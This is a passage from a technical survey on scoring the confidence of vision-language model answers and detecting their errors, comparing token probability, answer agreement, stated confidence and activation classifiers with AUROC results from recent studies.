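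Searching the answer for class names is less reliable, because an answer like "This is a husky, not a Samoyed" contains two. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) studied object names in captions from five models. CHAIR, a standard measure based on matching words, counted 30% to 68% of explicitly negated objects as false claims that the object was there.

A label can also span several tokens, and the way a developer combines their probabilities can change the ranking. The following values are invented.

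| Image | Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Eskimo dog | Siberian husky (wrong) | 0.62, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Samoyed | Samoyed (right) | 0.70, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The geometric mean ranks the wrong answer above the right one, unlike the product. Once the model has written "Siber", the rest of the name is nearly certain, so the later tokens raise the mean without adding evidence about the breed. But the product penalises long names.

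The model also splits a class's probability among different wordings. If it gives "Siberian husky" 0.59 and "husky" 0.25, the breed's total is 0.84, but a score for the written answer alone is 0.59. A developer with a fixed class list can avoid this by calculating the probability of each listed name and dividing each by their total. If "American Eskimo dog" gets 0.10 and "Samoyed" 0.03, the husky's share is 0.59/0.72, or 82%. The result is like MSP, but it requires a calculation for every name, which is slow with 1,000 classes.

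### Four ways to score the same answer

The table applies four kinds of confidence score to the wrong husky answer, again with invented values.

| Score | Calculation | Value | Labelled images needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Product of the answer's token probabilities | 0.59 | None |
| Agreement | Share of ten repeated answers that name the same breed | 0.80 | None |
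| Stated confidence | The model writes "9" on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.90 | None |
| Activation classifier | A small classifier reads the model's internal activations | 0.35 | Right and wrong answers for training |

Agreement requires the model to choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, since otherwise it would write the same answer every time. Here it writes "Siberian husky" six times, "husky" twice and two other breeds once each. Grouping the two husky wordings gives 8/10. With enough repeats, the share would approach the breed's total probability of 0.84, so agreement estimates that total when the token probabilities aren't available. Ten repeats give a standard error of about 12 points and take ten times as much computation as one answer. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because the repeated answers all match.

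Stated confidence needs only the model's text output. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) recommends considering it for commercial models whose token probabilities users can't see. Because the scale has only eleven values, many right and wrong answers tie. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, reduce ties by averaging over the probabilities of all eleven numbers:

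$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(c)$$

If the model gives "8", "9" and "10" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.88. This version needs access to token probabilities.

An activation classifier uses the vector $h$ of numbers inside the model at one token. The simplest version is a logistic regression,

$$\kappa = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that right answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0. The classifier can read $h$ at the end of the question, before the model has answered, or at the end of the answer. It resembles Lafon and colleagues' ViLU, except that its input comes from inside the model that writes the answer.

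For the other three scores, the developer can also use labelled images to choose the question wording or the way of combining tokens that ranks errors best. These scores need no training, so the developer can save most of the images for setting and testing the threshold.

### Yes/no questions and visual question answering

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, so it is the closest of the three to checking a class label. The questions in GQA and VQAv2 are more varied. For each model and benchmark, they selected 500 right and 500 wrong answers. They trained the classifiers on 20,000 labelled GQA questions and used another 5,000 to decide when to stop. The table gives AUROC in percent.

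| Benchmark | Model | Token probability | Classifier, end of question | Classifier, end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | InternVL3.5-2B | 77.9 | 80.4 | 74.2 |
| POPE | Molmo2-4B | 70.0 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
| POPE | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.4 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| POPE | Gemma-3-12B | 57.9 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| GQA | InternVL3.5-2B | 74.5 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| GQA | Molmo2-4B | 74.5 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| GQA | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 79.2 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
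| GQA | Gemma-3-12B | 57.1 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| VQAv2 | InternVL3.5-2B | 76.7 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| VQAv2 | Molmo2-4B | 79.8 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 83.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| VQAv2 | Gemma-3-12B | 67.5 | 70.5 | 78.3 |

Both classifiers beat token probability for every model on GQA, the dataset they were trained on. On VQAv2, token probability beat both classifiers for three of the four models. ViLU showed the same weakness when Lafon and colleagues tested it on new datasets. A developer without labelled examples of the new task would therefore often do better with token probability, although it does poorly for Gemma on all three benchmarks.

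Only one combination, Gemma on GQA, has results for all four kinds of score. Agreement had an AUROC of 55.2%, stated confidence 55.4% and token probability 57.1%, all far below the classifiers' 79% to 81%. With 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 57% is about 1.8 points, so the order of the three weaker scores could be due to chance. Gemma is also the model with the worst token probabilities, so these three scores may do better with other models.

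Some answers are wrong more often than others, so a score can partly predict errors without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues estimated that a score based only on the text of the answer would reach 64% to 68% on GQA, better than Gemma's token probability. In a dog classifier, such a score might flag every "husky" answer because those answers are often wrong, but it couldn't distinguish the white dog from the real huskies.

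They also separate AUROC into two parts, which helps to show this limit:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers have the same text, and the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs for pairs with the same answer and with different answers. For InternVL on GQA, $w$ is 0.04. If a detector had an AUROC of 85% on pairs with different answers but 50%, which is chance, on pairs with the same answer, its overall AUROC would be 83.6%. A high AUROC over many classes therefore doesn't show that a detector can tell wrong "husky" labels from right ones. The same arithmetic applies to CLIP.

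A second model can also judge whether the answer is correct, without labelled images. Across 12 pairings of an answering model with a different judging model, the judge's AUROC averaged 65.5% and ranged from 42.3% to 75.5%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the judge's score alone, so it is unclear whether adding it to token probability would help, as adding image similarity to MSP did for CLIP.

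All these results use unaltered images. Small, deliberate changes to an image can sometimes reverse a score's ranking without changing the model's answer.

### Longer answers weaken token probability

Developers often ask a model to reason before answering, which can add dozens of tokens to the label. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested long answers. Three models needed a reasoning prompt to produce them, and their median answer lengths ranged from 77 to 97 tokens. Token probability had an AUROC of 51.5% for InternVL, 54.0% for Molmo, 55.2% for LLaVA and 62.7% for Gemma. The classifier at the end of the question did better, at 67% to 70%, but it also scored lower than on most of the short-answer tests.

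One likely cause is that most tokens in a long answer depend more on wording than on the class. If "The dog has a thick coat" could also begin "This dog" or "Its coat", the first token may have a low probability even when the model finds one breed much more probable than the others. A simple remedy to test is to score only the tokens of the final class name. This score can still be too high, because the model predicts the name after writing text that supports it.

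*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to tokens that depend strongly on the image. It finds these tokens from the model's attention to the image and changes in its token probabilities. The half of the tokens most strongly linked to the image gave a higher AUROC than the other half, on average across the models and datasets tested. The method needs no second model, so it adds less computation than rival methods that use one.

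### Does stated confidence follow the reasoning?

Yang and colleagues examined whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written. They compared Qwen3-VL with VL-Calibration, a version that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence. VL-Calibration gives one number for what it sees and another for its reasoning. Its confidence score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value for either pulls the score down. For example, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.64.

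The table shows AUROC in percent before and after this training, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ten benchmarks are mostly mathematical. A-OKVQA, one of the ten, has questions about images that require general knowledge.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 53.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 | 76.8 |
| A-OKVQA | 58.4 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
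| MM-Vet | 69.5 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| GQA | 62.4 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

The average gain is over 20 points, but there is none on GQA and hardly any on MM-Vet, a set of mixed visual tasks. Training for calibrated confidence seems to help mainly on the kinds of questions in the ten-benchmark set. On GQA, it improved the 8B model's calibration but not its error detection, a pattern also seen in ordinary classifiers. The model's confidence moved closer to its accuracy, cutting the average calibration error from 0.338 to 0.246, but AUROC fell slightly.

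The size of the average gain is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the untrained 8B model an average AUROC of 66.4% on the ten benchmarks, not 56.1%. Yang and colleagues took the lower figure from the original VL-Calibration evaluation, so the prompts or test runs may have differed. Measured from 66.4%, the gain would be about 10 points instead of 21.

They then changed parts of the models' written reasoning on four mathematics benchmarks and measured how much the distribution of stated confidence moved. Replacing the final answer with another candidate barely moved the distribution in 58% to 72% of comparisons for the untrained 4B model, and in 78% to 89% after calibration training. In the dog example, this is like changing "husky" to "American Eskimo dog" and still getting a confidence of 9.

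Confidence was similarly stable when they replaced the description of the image, but this is weaker evidence of a fault. They had asked for replacement descriptions that were still consistent with the image and led to the same answer. If both descriptions are correct, the confidence should stay about the same.

A better test compares correct reasoning with a version containing one planted error. On a scale from 0 to 100, the untrained 4B model's confidence was on average only 5.9 points higher for the correct version. After training, the difference was 5.3 points. For the 8B model, it fell from 8.4 points before training to 6.5 after. These figures may understate how well the models respond to clear errors, because a separate model that compared the two versions identified the faulty one only 72% to 76% of the time.

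Yang and colleagues also hid all the written reasoning, but not the answer, from the model while it chose a confidence. The untrained models' confidence fell by 4.3 and 7.9 points. After calibration training, hiding the reasoning raised confidence by 1.2 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B model. The 1.2-point rise could be due to chance.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck" had no consistent effect on the models' confidence either. Confidence changed by at most 2 points after 78.5% of them in the untrained 4B model and 49.0% in the trained one. Some of this stability is reasonable, since the next sentence can resolve the doubt.

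A model's stated confidence can rank errors well even if it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, as long as it reflects how hard each question is. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could learn its usual accuracy at each level of difficulty and so appear well calibrated. This would help less in image classification, where the question is always the same and only the image differs. The stated confidence can flag the white dog only if it depends on the content of that photograph.

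### How many labelled examples a classifier needs

A developer with few labelled images has far fewer examples than the activation classifiers above used. Each model answered about 3,000 to 4,200 of the 20,000 GQA training questions wrongly. If a model is 90% accurate, a developer with 160 labelled images has about 16 wrong answers. The activation vectors contain 2,048 to 3,840 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any set of 160 images perfectly and still fail on new ones.

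*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers some evidence that a much smaller sample can work. It uses 50 question-answer triples to find a direction in a language model's activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Scoring an answer then takes a single dot product with that direction. The method reached an AUROC of 69.3%, substantially better than token probability, but it was tested on text-only models.

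A developer could adapt the idea by giving the model each labelled image with its true class name and then with wrong names. With ten classes, 160 images would give 160 right pairs and 1,440 wrong ones, even if the model made few errors. These wrong pairs may differ from the model's own errors. Hsu and colleagues found that detectors behaved quite differently when models were given another model's captions instead of their own, so the developer would still need the model's real errors for testing.

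In their main experiment, Hsu and colleagues tested detectors for hallucinated objects, meaning objects that a caption describes but the image doesn't contain. They used 53.3% of the images to fit each detector, 13.3% to set its threshold, and the remaining 33.3% to test it. They kept all object names from one image in the same group, so that a detector couldn't gain an advantage from seeing other words about the same image during fitting. A developer with few labelled images should likewise keep all crops and repeated answers for an image in one group.

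Applied to 160 images, this split gives about 85 for fitting, 21 for the threshold and 53 for the test. Hsu and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of the correctly named objects in the calibration images. If the model were 90% accurate, the 21 threshold images would include only about 19 correct answers, so one or two low scores would determine the threshold. A score that needs no training would free the 85 fitting images for setting the threshold.

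Their results also show why a fitted classifier should be compared with a simple baseline. A logistic regression on activations from the middle of the model separated hallucinated from correctly named objects with an AUROC of 87% to 92% across five models, compared with 59% to 72% for token probability. It used roughly 700 to 1,060 hallucinated objects for each model. But hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, and a word's position alone reached an AUROC of 81% for LLaVA-1.5. When the two groups were matched by position, the classifier's AUROC for that model fell from 87% to 76%. For the four newer models, it was still 83% to 89%.

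A few extra examples can correct a specific fault in a classifier already trained on many. The detectors often flagged "people" in "a bench for people to sit on", although the phrase doesn't mean that any people are there. Adding 20 such examples to the training set for LLaVA-1.5's classifier on middle activations cut the share it wrongly flagged from 52% to 23%, and about 100 examples cut it to 6%. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples for a similar correction, and their detectors then missed more real hallucinations.

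### Using prototypes and learned prompts with generated labels

The measures and sample-size calculations for contrastive models still apply, because they need only a score and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer. The few-shot methods are harder to transfer. Khanmohammadi, Yang, Hsu and their colleagues don't test visual prototypes or learned class prompts, and their experiments use questions or captions rather than a fixed list of image classes.

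Prototypes should be the easier method to adapt. If a model answers "husky", a separate image encoder can compare the photograph with stored husky images, whichever model chose the label. Lin and colleagues' Gaussian method could also work for this check. The developer would first have to map each answer to a class with stored images. An answer such as "a white dog", or a breed that isn't on the class list, has no prototype and needs a separate rule.

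TrustVLM's score adds MSP and image similarity with equal weight. For models that answer in text, this balance may change even for listed classes, because the probability of a four-token name can be low even when the model strongly favours that class. Normalising the probability over all listed names would give a value closer to MSP, and a few labelled images could be used to check whether equal weights still work.

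FSMisD would need larger changes, because a model that writes free text doesn't compare the image with a set of prompts. A developer could train vectors placed before the question instead, but would need a different loss to make wrong answers less probable than right ones.
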